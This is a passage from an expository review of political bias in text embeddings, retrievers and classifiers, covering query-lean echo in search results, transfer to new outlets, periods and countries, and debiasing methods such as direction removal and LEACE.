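A retriever could echo a query's lean simply by matching partisan words. To test this, Tang and colleagues scored each word by how much more often it appeared in one side's queries than in the other's. They added up the scores in each query and fitted

Δ = α + β(v_R − v_L) + ε

where Δ is the gap for a pair, and v_R and v_L are the vocabulary scores of the right- and left-leaning queries. The term α is the expected gap for two queries with the same vocabulary score, and ε is the remaining error. If partisan words explained the whole effect, α would be zero.

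For the paired queries, α was between 0.018 and 0.038 and significant for every retriever. The vocabulary score clearly mattered only for OpenAI's model, where controlling for it reduced the gap from 0.045 to 0.029. The researchers conclude that the bias depends on the query's political signal and not only on its vocabulary.

The result for BM25 casts doubt on that conclusion. BM25 responds only to words, so vocabulary must account for its entire gap. Yet the adjustment reduced that gap only from 0.043 to 0.038, the largest α for any retriever. The vocabulary score must therefore miss most of the ways words affect a search, so the gaps that remain for the dense retrievers could also come from words.

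One reason may be that the score measures which side's queries use a word, but not which side's articles do. A query that mixes strongly left- and right-leaning words equally also gets the same score as one made up of neutral words. The average difference between the two queries' scores was 28, with a standard deviation of 26, so relatively few pairs had equal scores and α is partly an extrapolation.

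For the Reddit questions, the same adjustment left no detectable gap for BGE (0.020) or Qwen3 (0.017). The gaps for Llama-Nemotron (0.148) and OpenAI (0.106) remained significant, while those for Octen (0.061) and BM25 (0.138) were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Liberals and conservatives also ask about different subjects, so even the significant gaps may not come from political lean alone.

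The unfiltered Reddit results are better evidence that the gap in dense retrievers doesn't depend on shared words. All five dense retrievers had a significant gap on those questions, and BM25 did not. But BM25 found few relevant articles for them, and there is no reason to expect irrelevant articles to lean either way.

### Reading political lean from query vectors

The researchers also used the paired queries to train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a query leaned left or right from its vector. They trained probes at every layer of the four open retrievers, but excluded OpenAI's model because outsiders can't see its inner layers. The probes achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 85 per cent.

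A second set of probes measured how much information about political lean each layer added to the retriever's initial word vectors, which ignore context. Most layers added some, except in BGE. The vectors therefore record lean through more than individual words, probably including how words combine.

Tang and colleagues say this is necessary for an echo that doesn't depend on vocabulary, but doesn't prove there is one. A vector can contain information that has little effect on its distance from any article. GPT-5 mini wrote all the queries, so the probes may have learned differences in how it imitates the left and the right. To test whether the information affects search results, researchers could remove the direction that separates left from right in the query vectors and repeat the searches.

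### What caused the echo

The study doesn't show that news in the retrievers' training data caused the echo. The retrievers learned from mixed text, which the researchers did not vary. BM25 learns no associations from a training corpus and still had one of the largest gaps, so an echo is not evidence that a retriever learned from slanted news.

Researchers could test how training on news affects retrieval by building two retrievers from the same model, one after continued pretraining on left-leaning outlets and the other on right-leaning outlets, as Feng and colleagues did for their detectors. If the outlets' slant created a fixed preference, the two retrievers would return articles with different leans even for neutral queries.

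### Searches with neutral questions

Audits that use neutral queries can detect a fixed preference, but their findings differ on its direction. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) searched a balanced set of articles labelled by AllSides, using queries that named a topic but no political side. All six retrievers returned more relevant articles from the right than from the left.

The numbers of articles are small, however. For the retriever TART, the shares were 66.7 per cent right, 33.3 per cent left and no centre, which would fit a total of three articles. The shares for each of the other retrievers would fit a total of 111 or fewer. The largest of these totals, 111, would mean that 44 articles leaned right and 29 left, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. The retrievers also answered the same queries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six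 independent tests would be.

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite lean in GTE-base, a small dense retriever. The researchers used 200 neutral questions on disputed subjects such as gun control to search a collection of social media posts, news articles and congressional newsletters, and looked only at the first result for each question. The average was −0.43 on a scale from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative). The researchers point out that this figure includes any lean in the collection itself.

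The collection being searched probably accounts for much of the bias. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) tested the same retriever on equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, and it scored only −0.12. Over 200 questions, that means 112 liberal first results and 88 conservative ones, a difference within the range of chance. The evidence for a fixed preference is therefore weak, and there is no reason to expect every retriever to have the same one.

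A tendency to return documents that agree with the query has turned up more consistently. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) entered opposing statements as queries, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" and "ChatGPT will do more good than harm." In a search of Wikipedia, every retriever they tested returned more documents that agreed with the statement it received. Their statements were openly one-sided, whereas many of Tang's queries only hint at a side.

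### From search results to a chatbot's answer

The 2026 study of GTE-base also measured how retrieved text affects a chatbot. Its authors varied the proportions of liberal and conservative statements at each position in the results, then asked four language models to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer. A simple equation predicted the outcome well:

answer lean = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + b

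Here E₁ is the average lean of the first result, w₁ is its influence on the answer, and b is mostly the model's own lean. The equation explained 90 to 99 per cent of the variation in the models' political lean for combinations that the researchers had not used to fit it.

Retrieval made the answers less one-sided in this test, because the models leaned further left than the retrieved statements did. Llama's score went from −0.72 without retrieval to −0.25 with five retrieved statements, and Qwen's from −0.80 to −0.42. On the questions Mistral answered, its score went from about −0.65 to −0.38. Its score across all questions moved further left, from −0.225 to −0.365, because without retrieval it refused to answer 65.5 per cent of them, and each refusal counted as zero.

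The experiment probably overstates how closely a chatbot follows its sources in ordinary use. The prompt required the models to choose an answer based on the retrieved text and didn't let them present both sides. Kim and colleagues found that models vary in how much they follow retrieved text on political questions, with Google's Gemma models following it least.

Neither experiment used queries with a political lean, and Tang and colleagues did not generate any answers. If OpenAI's full 0.045 gap carried over to a chatbot's forced choices between two answers, right-leaning questions would receive about two more conservative answers per 100 than left-leaning questions. A real chatbot may also respond directly to the question's lean, so a full test would need to vary the question and the retrieved text separately.

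### Whether an echo is a fault

Results that echo a query may be what a similarity search should return. Someone who asks what a higher minimum wage would cost small businesses needs an article about those costs more than one about poverty. Tang's paired queries share a story and an angle, but they often ask for different facts, so some of the measured gap may arise because different articles are relevant to each query.

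*Beyond Relevance* treats it as a defect when a retriever fails to follow the user's perspective, such as when a user wants material for an essay opposing a claim and receives articles that support it. Retrievers handled such requests poorly. When a query explicitly asked for left-wing, right-wing or centrist coverage of a topic, even the best retriever put the target article in its top five results only 17.6 per cent of the time.

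Asking for one side is different from phrasing a question in a way that assumes it. Tang and colleagues accept that tailoring results to a user is not harmful in itself, but they worry that a system which regularly confirms what people already think could deepen polarisation. They did not test this on readers, but *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how search terms affect beliefs.

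In six of those studies, researchers randomly assigned participants to search Google for one of two opposed phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their phrases by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a follow-up, participants saw identical results whichever phrase they received, and the groups' beliefs did not differ. The search results, rather than the wording of the search, had therefore changed people's beliefs.

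Most people don't seem to want this confirmation. When participants wrote their own searches about the health effects of a food or drink, only 8 per cent said they were trying to confirm what they believed. According to Scientific American, people who received broader results rated them as useful and relevant as standard ones. These findings concern Google, whose ranking uses much more than embeddings. The assigned phrases were also blunter than most of Tang's queries. The findings show that an echo can affect beliefs, but not that replacing one article in every four to nine pairs of searches would do so.

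An echo is easiest to call a fault when a neutral reader would want to see both sides and the collection contains them. Chen and Choi found that retrievers often miss perspectives the collection contains. In a large web collection, the combined top 100 results from several retrievers covered every perspective for 89 per cent of questions, but no single retriever's top five did so for more than about 40 per cent on average. However, *PRISM* (2025), which builds embeddings of political bias, found a trade-off between how politically varied the retrieved news was and how closely it matched the subject.

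### News recommendation

A recommender can echo a reader's political views more strongly over time, because it chooses new articles based on the ones the reader has liked. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 102 US voters and 40,000 political articles, divided equally among five AllSides ratings. Half the participants could only vote articles up or down, while the others could also use sliders to set the topics and political stance they wanted.

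Both groups steered the system towards less politically diverse news. Many people with sliders moved away from the extremes and concentrated on the centre, which also reduced diversity. The recommender represented articles by weighted word counts, not embeddings, so this narrowing doesn't depend on learned associations. The results don't show whether a dense retriever would make the narrowing stronger.

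A recommender can also favour some politicians in ways a left-right average would miss. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, 2026) audited the News section of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Among political content, far-left and far-right figures were both disproportionately visible, and users' accumulated preferences could not fully explain this pattern. Five far-left and five far-right videos would have a lean of zero on Tang's scale, the same as ten centrist ones. YouTube does not publish the details of its recommender, so the audit can't show whether embeddings contributed.

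## What happens outside the original outlets, country and period

Developers often apply an embedding to outlets, countries and years that its training text did not cover. A company might still be scoring Canadian headlines with vectors trained on American news from 2015. The model may lose accuracy because the new text uses words differently, or it may stay accurate but reproduce the slant of its training text.

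A sentiment program can become less accurate on a new outlet without favouring a party. Suppose it labels 90 of 100 headlines correctly on its original outlets but only 60 on the new one, and its errors favour two rival parties equally. Another program might label 90 of 100 correctly on both the original outlets and the new one, but make all its errors against one party because it carries over a bias from the hostile outlets it was trained on.

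An accuracy test would miss this bias, as in the Chinese headline experiment by Yang and Roberts. To detect it, researchers have to count the errors for each side and compare the model with one trained on different text.

Most research on new domains measures only accuracy, usually of classifiers that predict whether a text leans left or right. The results are still relevant to embeddings, because a classifier and a political axis both depend on political words keeping the same associations in the new text.

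### New outlets

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, tested how well a classifier works on outlets absent from its training data. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with labels of left, centre or right from AllSides, and deleted the names of authors and outlets from the text. They treated the labels as ratings of individual articles, but only 1,080 articles (3.11 per cent) had a label that differed from their outlet's, so most labels may repeat the outlet's rating.

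The test set contained 100 articles from each of 12 outlets. The training set included other articles from those outlets in one version of the experiment and no articles from them in the other. The table gives the percentage of test articles that each model labelled correctly. The LSTM, an older type of neural network, took static GloVe vectors as input.

| Model | Outlets seen in training | Outlets not seen in training |
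|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.83 | 36.75 |
| LSTM | 66.17 | 32.30 |

On unseen outlets, both models did worse than giving every article the most common label, which would have scored 41.67 per cent. BERT placed about 27 per cent of these articles on the opposite side, labelling left as right or right as left. This share can be calculated from its average error, which was 0.90 when left, centre and right count as 0, 1 and 2. Each wrong label adds 1 or 2 to the total error, so subtracting the share of wrong labels (0.63) from the average leaves the share of two-step errors.

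BERT had probably learned the outlets' styles. If a left-leaning outlet in the training set writes "Mr. Trump" and a right-leaning one writes "Trump", a classifier can separate them by looking for "Mr.", but it will then mislabel a right-leaning newspaper that also uses courtesy titles. In a separate test, BERT correctly identified which of 73 outlets had published an article 80 per cent of the time. About 97 per cent of articles have the same label as their outlet, so a program that could only recognise outlets would label about 78 per cent of articles correctly (0.80 × 0.97), not counting any it got right after naming the wrong outlet. That is close to BERT's score on familiar outlets, so the score is not evidence that BERT had learned anything about politics.

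The 43-point fall on unseen outlets is too large to dismiss, but the exact score is uncertain because the researchers trained each model once and all the test articles came from 12 outlets. If an outlet's style determines the label, a model will tend to label that outlet's 100 articles all correctly or all incorrectly.

Baly and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by training BERT on sets of three articles. Two had the same political label but came from different outlets, and the third came from the same outlet as one of them but had a different label. Training moved the vectors of the first two closer together and pushed the third away, which raised accuracy on unseen outlets to 51.41 per cent. Each set needed two articles from one outlet with different labels, so at least one had to differ from the outlet's own label. All 35,017 sets therefore relied on the 1,080 articles that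 did, and more such articles might have raised accuracy further.

Adding the profiles of each outlet's Twitter followers raised accuracy further, to 72 per cent. The follower profiles alone, without the article's text, gave 62.69 per cent accuracy, so much of that improvement comes from rating the outlet rather than the article.

Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, tested nine published classifiers on 12 collections of American political text and found similar problems. They used F1 scores, averaged over the labels and multiplied by 100. One classifier, trained on a collection of short statements written by GPT-4, scored 82 on that collection but only 16 to 18 on five of the seven news collections, about what it would get by giving every article the same label.

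Scores do not always fall on a new collection. The best classifier that recognised all three labels was trained on Baly's articles and scored 65 on them. It scored 68 on articles collected by Spliethöver and colleagues, but only 46 on another AllSides collection. News collections often share outlets, so recognising an outlet's style could also help in some of these tests.

Volf and Simko also ran a political-text detector on the Spliethöver collection. It classified only 33 per cent of the articles as political, and when the researchers checked the others, they found that most were not about politics. A classifier trained on such articles can learn an outlet's style, but little about its politics.

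### Embeddings built to represent slant

*PRISM* tries to separate political slant from general meaning by building an embedding in which each number has a political interpretation. The program groups news articles by subject and keeps the subjects that outlets with widely differing AllSides ratings cover. A language model then describes the typical left-wing and right-wing positions on each subject. A second model scores how well an article matches each description, from 0 to 1, and the article's value on that subject is

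e = match with the right-wing position − match with the left-wing position

An article that matches the right-wing position on health care funding at 0.8 and the left-wing one at 0.1 gets 0.7 on that dimension. Subjects that aren't among the most relevant to the article get zero.

Each training article takes its outlet's AllSides rating as its label, so the method inherits the weaknesses of outlet labels. The researchers used two collections, NewsSpectrum (250,000 articles from 961 outlets) and BigNews (3.6 million articles from 13 outlets). They trained the same simple classifier on several embeddings and measured the percentage of articles it labelled correctly. The embeddings included POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa trained further on BigNews, and AnglE, a general-purpose embedding.

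| Embedding | NewsSpectrum | BigNews |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 86.1 | 73.5 |
| POLITICS | 51.3 | 85.7 |
| AnglE | 48.4 | 69.0 |

POLITICS had already trained on the BigNews test articles, which explains its high score there. The PRISM paper takes PRISM's lead on NewsSpectrum as evidence that it generalises better. But PRISM drew its subjects and training labels from other articles in the same two collections, so NewsSpectrum was new only to POLITICS. If the test articles came from outlets that PRISM had trained on, house style could also account for some of its 86.1 per cent score. A split by outlet, like Baly's, would settle this by keeping the test outlets out of the training data.

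The researchers acknowledge that they tested only English-language news from the United States and did not test whether the embedding keeps working as politics changes. Other countries would need their own news collections and ratings. They also warn that a dimension may mix an article's subject with its position on it. All these experiments measure accuracy, not whether PRISM's errors favour one side.

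### New kinds of author and text

News embeddings are often used in programs that read other kinds of text, such as social media posts. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) tested how the type of author affects a classifier that predicts whether a Twitter user is a Republican or a Democrat. They collected tweets from 397 politicians, 1,837 users who stated their politics in their profiles, and 262 typical users, who sometimes discussed politics but did not state a side. Paid raters judged each typical user's party from up to ten tweets.

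The classifier used each group's most distinctive words and hashtags, along with facts such as how often a person tweeted. When trained and tested on the same group, it correctly classified 91 per cent of the politicians, 84 per cent of the users who stated their politics and 68 per cent of the typical users. About 60 per cent of the typical users were Democrats, so labelling them all Democrats would have been only 8 points less accurate.

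The published figures conflict on how much accuracy the classifier loses when it moves from politicians to typical users. The introduction gives an accuracy of 11 per cent on typical users. With only two possible labels, reversing every answer would then be right 89 per cent of the time, far better than any classifier in the study did on these users. The figure in the results table could be either 66 or 54 per cent, because Cohen and Ruths do not specify whether the rows show the training groups or the test groups. At 66 per cent, politicians' tweets would be almost as useful for training as typical users' own, while at 54 per cent the classifier would do worse than always answering "Democrat".

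Politicians and typical users differ more clearly in vocabulary. The hashtag "#obamacare" was the fifth most used among politicians but ranked 4,113th among typical users, and the two groups' classifiers shared only 9 per cent of their most useful features. A classifier based on embeddings might perform better, since it can treat related words alike, but this study did not test one.

In *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, Yan, Lavoie and Das compared speeches in Congress, articles from the websites Salon (liberal) and Townhall (conservative), and pages from the online encyclopedias RationalWiki (liberal) and Conservapedia (conservative). The table shows how often a classifier based on word pairs would rank a random conservative text as more conservative than a random liberal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

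| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the encyclopedias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Encyclopedias | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The only substantial transfer was from Congress to the two websites. One reason may be that new phrases tended to appear in Congress first and on the websites about two days later. A method designed to adapt classifiers to new text raised the score for this transfer only from 0.67 to 0.69. Another paper on the same three kinds of writing, *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, found that transfer from Congress to the media worked better on some topics than others.

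Yan and colleagues argue that the labels mean different things in different sources. When they added speeches from Congress to a classifier's training articles from Salon and Townhall, its accuracy on those websites never improved and usually fell. If both kinds of text expressed the same division between left and right, the extra examples should not have reduced accuracy. House style is another possible reason, since telling Salon from Townhall partly means recognising the publication rather than its politics.

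In a practical test, the researchers used the three classifiers to rank 500 Wikipedia administrators from liberal to conservative by the text they had added to political pages. The rankings had almost no correlation with each other. The classifier trained on Congress ranked one administrator as the most liberal, while the one trained on the encyclopedias ranked the same person 487th. Nobody knows the administrators' real politics, but at most one of these rankings can be close to correct.

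Television news gives a similar result. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict politicians' voting scores from the phrases in their speeches. On speeches, its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real scores, but on 250 segments of television news they correlated at only 0.225 with human ratings of slant.

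### New periods

A classifier can become out of date even when the outlets stay the same. Yan and colleagues trained one on Salon and Townhall articles from 2006 and tested it on articles from each later year up to 2014. It scored 0.87 on the 2007 articles, and its scores generally declined after that. The training set had only 143 Townhall articles, so a classifier trained on more data might have stayed accurate for longer.

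An outlet's slant can also change. Dutta and colleagues measured this in 408,464 episodes that six American television stations broadcast between January 2013 and March 2025. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated a sample of 86,131 segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). A neural network learned to predict those ratings from embeddings of the text, then scored the other 3.4 million segments. On the 250 segments that people had also rated, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings.

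| Station | Average, 2013–2016 | Average, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC | 46.1 | 34.3 |
| CNN | 50.2 | 42.0 |
| Fox News | 68.6 | 74.9 |

MSNBC and CNN moved left after Donald Trump became president, and back towards the centre after Joe Biden's election in 2020. Fox News moved right after every election, whichever party won. ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to 50 throughout. Slant therefore changed with the party in power at two of the six stations. Trump was the only Republican president in the period, so MSNBC and CNN may have been responding to him rather than to his party.

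Dutta and colleagues' results suggest what could go wrong when embeddings trained on one year's news are used in later years, although the study did not compare embeddings from different years. Suppose a station's transcripts from a Republican presidency contain 10,000 windows of text, with "president" in 400 and "scandal" in 100. The words would share 4 windows by chance, but they share 16, so their PMI is log2 4 = 2. Under the next president, a Democrat, they share only 4 windows, with the other counts unchanged. A new embedding would give them a PMI of 0, but the old one would still give them 2. A sentiment program that uses the old embedding would score headlines about the Democratic president lower because of what the station reported about a Republican.

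The old slant would then count against the current president, even if the station now leans the other way. A contextual embedding may avoid some of this if the sentence makes clear which president it means. But it can't have learned associations for a politician who became known after its training ended.

Training on a longer period would not necessarily help. With equal amounts of MSNBC text from before and after the start of 2017, the average rating would be about 40, which matches neither period. The choice of years also affected the models that Feng and colleagues trained on text from before and after Trump took office.

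Tools for measuring bias also go out of date. Gordon and colleagues chose their word pairs for American politics in 2019, and an outlet's label may not fit its older articles. MSNBC's median rating ranged from about 50 at its most neutral to 26.7 at its most liberal, so a single "Left" label for the whole period would mislabel much of its early coverage.

Newer models can stay accurate on later text. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, yet its ratings agreed with human ratings as closely on segments broadcast after that date (a correlation of 0.94) as on earlier ones (0.92). The comparison uses only 250 segments, and the latest were broadcast less than a year and a half after the cutoff.

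### A political direction shared by politicians and outlets

There is also evidence that what a language model learns about one kind of political subject can apply to another. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians. Before a model wrote anything, they recorded the vectors from its attention heads, the components that combine information from different words in the text. For each head they fitted

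ŷ = θ · x

where x is the head's vector for a politician, ŷ is the predicted ideology and θ is the direction that best predicts the politician's real score. The scores come from votes in Congress and run from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). With Llama 2, the average prediction of the 32 best heads had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the scores of politicians left out of the fitting.

The researchers then prompted the model to write as various news outlets and predicted the outlets' slant using the same directions, without refitting them. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. The directions transferred much better than the phrase-based model did between Congress and television.

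However, Llama 2 received the outlets' names, not their articles. It could have learned from other text that people call Fox News conservative, as they do certain senators. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) found that names alone carry much of this information. When the prompt asked Llama 2 only to reverse the letters of a politician's name, the best attention head still predicted the politician's ideology with a correlation of 0.77. The model may therefore represent the reputations of politicians and outlets in the same way, even though the two use different language.

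A shared direction could help a model stay accurate in a new domain, but it could also introduce slant there. If the training text had linked the conservative end of the direction with dishonesty, the model might apply that association to a conservative newspaper that the text never discussed. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang moved models along such directions to see how their behavior on other political tasks changed. According to Nourji's summary, the learned direction carried over to detecting political bias but not to simulating how people would vote.

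### New countries

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) compares parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain on two dimensions instead of a single left-right axis. The first covers economic policy, from left to right, and the second covers social and cultural questions, from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist.

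They had language models vote on real parliamentary proposals, 2,701 of them Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish. They fitted an equation that predicts experts' placement of each party from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In the Netherlands, the models' economic positions were close to those of progressive parties such as D66 and GroenLinks-PvdA. But on the cultural dimension, those parties scored about 1 to 2, while the models scored about 5 to 6, nearer to the Christian Democrats. In Norway, the models were close to the progressive parties on both dimensions. In Spain, they formed a diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre.

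The positions are approximate because the equations are based on 9 to 15 parties per country, and a model's tendency to approve any proposal could be mistaken for political views. The contrast between the two dimensions still matters for embeddings, because a single axis can hide it.

Suppose an axis based on American parties gives equal weight to economic and cultural positions, with negative numbers for the left and positive numbers for the right. A party at −3 on economics and +3 on culture gets

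position = (−3 + 3) / √2 = 0

The axis would give a party that is economically left-wing and culturally traditional the same score as a centrist party at 0 on both dimensions, so the first party would look moderate on everything.

Nourji compared how well language models represent the ideology of American and European politicians. The best attention heads' predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 with the ideology scores of members of the US Congress, but only 0.42 to 0.67 with those of members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004. The correlations for Congress in the same years were 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the European data does not explain the gap. One likely reason is that English-language training text mentions members of the European Parliament less often.

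The heads that worked best for one parliament also tended to work best for the other, which suggests that the models process the two kinds of politics partly in the same places. But Nourji fitted new directions to the European politicians, so the experiment didn't test whether a direction learned from American politics would place them correctly. Baly and colleagues left transfer between languages to future work and cautioned that left, centre and right don't correspond exactly across countries, even within the West.

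The best evidence that slant can cross languages is an experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which Chinese state news also affected Llama 2's answers in other languages. To test news embeddings similarly, researchers could train one copy of a multilingual model on left-leaning American outlets and another on right-leaning ones, then build a sentiment program from each copy in the same way. If the two programs were equally accurate on Spanish headlines but scored Spain's parties differently, the American slant would have crossed into Spanish.

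## Remedies and restrictions on use

A developer who finds political bias in an embedding can change the vectors, the training text or the system that uses them. If the bias remains, the developer can restrict what the embedding is used for. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on gender or on the source of a text, but few on politics.

### Removing a direction from the vectors

The simplest remedy removes one direction from every vector. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) gives the steps for gender. Subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", and scale the result to length 1 to get b. Then replace each word vector w with

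w′ = w − (w · b) b

The dot product w · b measures how far a word's vector w extends along a unit vector b, so subtracting (w · b)b from w leaves a vector with no component along b. If b is (1, 0), a word at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0, 0.8). For political bias, b would be the political axis.

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, applying this correction to word2vec or GloVe is equivalent to training without error on an unbiased corpus. But the guarantee covers only the word pairs that define the direction, and it requires vectors at their original lengths, whereas the 2018 recipe starts from vectors scaled to length 1.

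Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested what gender information remains after the correction. They examined the Google News vectors with the gender direction removed, and a GloVe embedding trained to put most gender information in one number that users can drop. They first used a clustering program to split 1,000 strongly gendered words, such as sporting terms and occupations like "nurse", into two groups without gender labels. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 such words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table gives the percentage of words grouped or classified correctly before and after the correction.

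| Test | Google News vectors | GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9, 92.5 | 100, 85.6 |
| Classifier | 98.25, 88.88 | 98.65, 96.53 |

The correction hid the bias from the usual measure but left most of it recoverable, because words keep their similarity to each other. After the correction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

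The same could happen with politics. Suppose two words that right-wing outlets favour are both at (0.6, 0.8, 0), two that left-wing outlets favour are both at (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and the first coordinate is the political axis. Removing that axis gives (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8). All four words now score zero on the axis, but the two pairs still have different vectors, so a sentiment program can learn to treat them differently.

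Gonen and Goldberg chose the words that were originally most biased, so their percentages probably overstate how much gender information remains in an ordinary word. Recoverable information does harm only if a later program uses it. Still, a score of zero on the axis is poor evidence that a program will treat both sides alike.

The gender correction exempts words such as "mother" and "queen" because they are gendered by definition. A political correction would need a similar list of exemptions, and people would disagree about what belongs on it. Senators' names are one candidate, because removing the political axis from them would delete the party information needed to search for Republican senators. Few people would exempt "taxpayer", but whether to exempt "pro-life" is harder to decide.

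Removing a single direction from an embedding would probably leave much of its political information in place. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, studied BERT vectors for political terms in Reddit forums from 2013 to 2019. For each year, they looked for the smallest set of dimensions that could predict which forums shared users, assuming that such forums tend to share an ideology. The method kept between 6 and 19 of BERT's 768 dimensions, depending on the year, and predicted almost as well as with all of them. The exact number depends partly on how heavily the method penalises extra dimensions, and forums can also share users for reasons other than ideology.

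### Erasing a label

A developer with labelled articles can do without word pairs. A method called LEACE finds the smallest change to the vectors that removes any linear trace of a label. If X is an article's vector and C its label, LEACE chooses the matrix P that makes

average of | PX − X |²

as small as possible while keeping the covariance of PX and C at zero. With two labels, such as left and right, zero covariance means that the two groups of articles have the same average vector. No linear classifier can then do better than one that ignores the vectors.

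Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used LEACE to remove traces of a document's source from embeddings. Before the correction, grouping newspaper articles and summaries of congressional bills by similarity tended to separate the two kinds of document even when they covered the same policy. After the correction, the groups matched the documents' subjects better with all ten embeddings tested. With GIST-small, the share of documents that belonged to their group's main subject rose from 38 to 55 per cent. The correction did not harm the two embeddings tested on other search tasks.

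LEACE could erase an outlet's political rating in the same way, though Fan and colleagues did not test this. In one of their tests, which used pairs of English news articles from dozens of outlets, erasing the outlet did not improve the search for matching articles. Many outlets had only a handful of articles, and the researchers suggest merging similar outlets first. Merging them by political rating would produce larger groups, but it would also introduce all the weaknesses of outlet labels.

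Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half the left-wing articles have the value −1 on some dimension, the other half have +1, and all the right-wing articles have 0. Both averages are 0, but a program that checks whether the value is 0 would identify every article's side. LEACE does not protect against such nonlinear programs, which include most neural networks.

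Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, tried to close this gap. They train one network to compress each vector and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the label. Training also penalizes any information about the label that remains in the compressed version. If the rebuilding is perfect and no such information remains, the compressed version has lost only the information about the label. Training only approximates this, but in tests on attributes such as gender, the method removed more information about the attribute than earlier methods while keeping more of what the task needed.

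The proof assumes that the label is independent of everything worth keeping. When the two are related, no method can fully erase one and fully preserve the other. In a simulation, small departures from independence did little damage. In news the departure may be large, because an outlet's choice of stories is part of its slant. If right-wing outlets write more about immigration, erasing their label may also remove some of the embedding's information about immigration.

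### Balancing the training text

A developer who can retrain the embedding might use equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing news. Equal amounts don't place the associations halfway between the two sides. Take newspapers A and B again, each with 10,000 windows of text, 200 containing "immigration" and 500 containing "crime". The words share 40 windows in A and 10 in B, so their PMI is 2 in A and 0 in B. Pooling the papers gives

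PMI = log2 [ 50 × 20,000 / (400 × 1,000) ] = log2 2.5 = 1.32

The halfway point is 1. PMI is the logarithm of a ratio, and pooling the text averages the ratios (4 and 1) before taking the logarithm, which puts the result closer to the stronger association. Reaching 1 would take twice as much text from B as from A. A pair of words more strongly associated in B would need more text from A instead, so no single mix of outlets can put every pair at its halfway point.

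The unit of counting also matters. If the numbers of articles were equal but those in A were twice as long, A would supply two-thirds of the windows and the PMI would rise to 1.58. A developer must also decide how to treat centrist outlets. In Rozado and al-Gharbi's comparison, most of them had associations in the same direction as left-leaning outlets, so a corpus with equal thirds from the left, centre and right would probably lean left on their scale.

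Feng and colleagues object that filtering partisan material from training data risks censorship and could exclude some people from political participation. Detectors built from their corpora of ordinary news and discussion made different errors, even though the corpora contained no hateful text. Deleting selected text can lower a bias score, as Brunet and colleagues showed for gender, but the developer must first choose which score to lower.

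Balancing the articles that a retriever searches is easier because it requires no retraining, but it does not remove the echo, which Tang and colleagues found in a balanced collection.

### What a correction should aim for

Even a perfect method of correction would need a target, and there is no agreed target for political balance. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) audited results about European Parliament elections by sorting parties into five groups, from the radical left to the radical right, and counting how often the results mentioned each group. For neutral queries, the paper notes, "it is not obvious what the expected frequencies should be."

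Suppose the five groups hold 10, 25, 15, 35 and 15 per cent of the seats, from left to right. Equal attention to each group would give the two left-wing groups 40 per cent of the mentions and the two right-wing groups 40 per cent. Attention in proportion to seats would give the same pairs 35 and 50 per cent. Both rules are reasonable, but a search system that satisfied one would look biased under the other. Targets based on votes, candidates or recent news events would be different too.

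The same disagreement affects word vectors. Setting every politician's score to zero on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant would erase the difference between a politician convicted of fraud and one with no convictions.

A more modest goal, which doesn't require a neutral vector, is to balance errors across parties in a particular task. For example, a developer can require a sentiment program to mistake positive headlines for negative ones, and negative for positive, at similar rates for each party. This requires human labels, which also need checking. In the Polish sentiment study, removing the labelled posts that named politicians shrank the gaps between parties.

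### Combining partisan models

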